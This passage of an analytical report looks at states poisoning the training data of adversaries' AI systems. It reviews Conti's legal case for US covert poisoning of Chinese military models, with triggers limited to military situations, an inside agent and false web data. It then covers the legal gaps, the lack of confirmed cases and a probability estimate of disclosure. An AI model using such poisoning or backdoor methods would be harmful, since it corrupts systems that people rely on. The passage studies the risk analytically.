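Officers and analysts elsewhere have similar ideas. A March 2025 opinion article in C4ISRNET, *US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence*, called for an American doctrine of AI countermeasures that would include polluting China's language models. In *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming*, 張 urges Taiwan's navy to use data pollution and tactical deception against the AI that China's military uses in its war games.

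Conti's article in the Lieber Institute series gives the fullest legal case, arguing that data poisoning fits the definition of covert action in Title 50 of the US Code. The definition covers activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without the government acknowledging its role. The president must approve covert action in a formal finding, and Congress must receive notice. Conti argues that the United States could begin poisoning data in peacetime, as preparation for a possible conflict. He thinks an agent inside a foreign laboratory or contractor would be the most effective means, but also the most difficult and dangerous.

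He would borrow three principles from the law of armed conflict, though he acknowledges that they do not bind such operations in peacetime. The operation should target only military systems, any trigger should work only in clearly military situations to limit harm to civilians, and the operation should offer a concrete military advantage.

Conti raises several practical objections himself. China and Russia are working on defences, such as trusted datasets and monitoring for odd behaviour. They could retaliate with poisoning of their own, and the United States is especially exposed because it relies on open, commercial and foreign data. If a poisoned system killed civilians, its owner could blame Washington. Poisoning might also erode trust in AI around the world. He concludes that protecting American forces justifies the risk if there is proper oversight.

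The legal case has gaps that Conti doesn't discuss. The covert action statute forbids operations intended to influence American politics, public opinion, policies or media. False data planted on the open web to mislead a Chinese model would also reach American models. The operation might still be lawful because that effect wasn't intended, but its lawyers would have to defend a foreseeable side effect. Title 50 may also be the wrong framework for the military's part in the operation, because since 2018 US law has treated many secret military operations in cyberspace as traditional military activities, which fall outside the definition of covert action. The Pentagon might then not need a presidential finding, the safeguard that Conti relies on.

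His own example also shows how hard it would be to protect civilians. An enemy drone that learned to confuse American military vehicles with civilian trucks might spare some American vehicles, but it might also fire on civilian trucks. The Americans could not correct the error without revealing what they had done.

### No confirmed case

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone poisoning a government intelligence system. Hershkovitz cites four cases to argue that the threat is practical: Microsoft's Tay chatbot, the research on Wikipedia and the LAION image sets, the Pravda network, and a 2018 study of a model for dosing warfarin, a blood thinner. These cases show that the methods can work, but two are research demonstrations and none involves an intelligence system.

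Former officials have not given real examples publicly. One who led the CIA's digital transformation wrote in The Cipher Brief that attacks on AI are "not theoretical". But the article gives only imaginary examples, such as a bank whose loan software an insider has corrupted and a drone that mistakes enemy vehicles for civilian infrastructure. The author may know of real cases that are secret.

The Pravda network is probably the closest public example of a state-linked operation. The Ukrainian Week's *Data poisoning* describes Russian narratives as becoming embedded in the "knowledge base" of AI. That description concerns public chatbots, and data voids may explain much of the effect. Volz and colleagues did not report that the intruders in the November 2026 breach altered any data.

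How much this lack of reported attacks proves depends on how likely a successful attack would be to become public. The agency would have to notice an error and trace it to planted data, and then somebody would have to disclose the attack. If the chances of these steps are 30, 50 and 20 percent, only 3 percent of successful attacks would become public. The chance of disclosure could well be lower than 20 percent, because an agency that finds planted data may prefer to keep quiet and watch what the attacker does next.

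Take somebody who thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a state has poisoned an intelligence system at least once. For a single attack with a 3 percent chance of becoming public, the absence of any report should lower that estimate only to

(0.30 × 0.97) / (0.30 × 0.97 + 0.70) ≈ 29 percent

The same calculation gives about 15 percent for a crude attack with a 60 percent chance of becoming public. The lack of public cases is therefore decent evidence against attacks that cause obvious damage, but almost no evidence against a single well-hidden attack. It is not evidence for hidden attacks either, since there would also be no public cases if nobody had tried.

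The lack of publicly known attacks is stronger evidence against the idea that poisoning is already common. If states had carried out 50 successful attacks, each with an independent 3 percent chance of becoming public, the chance that none had become public would be only 22 percent.
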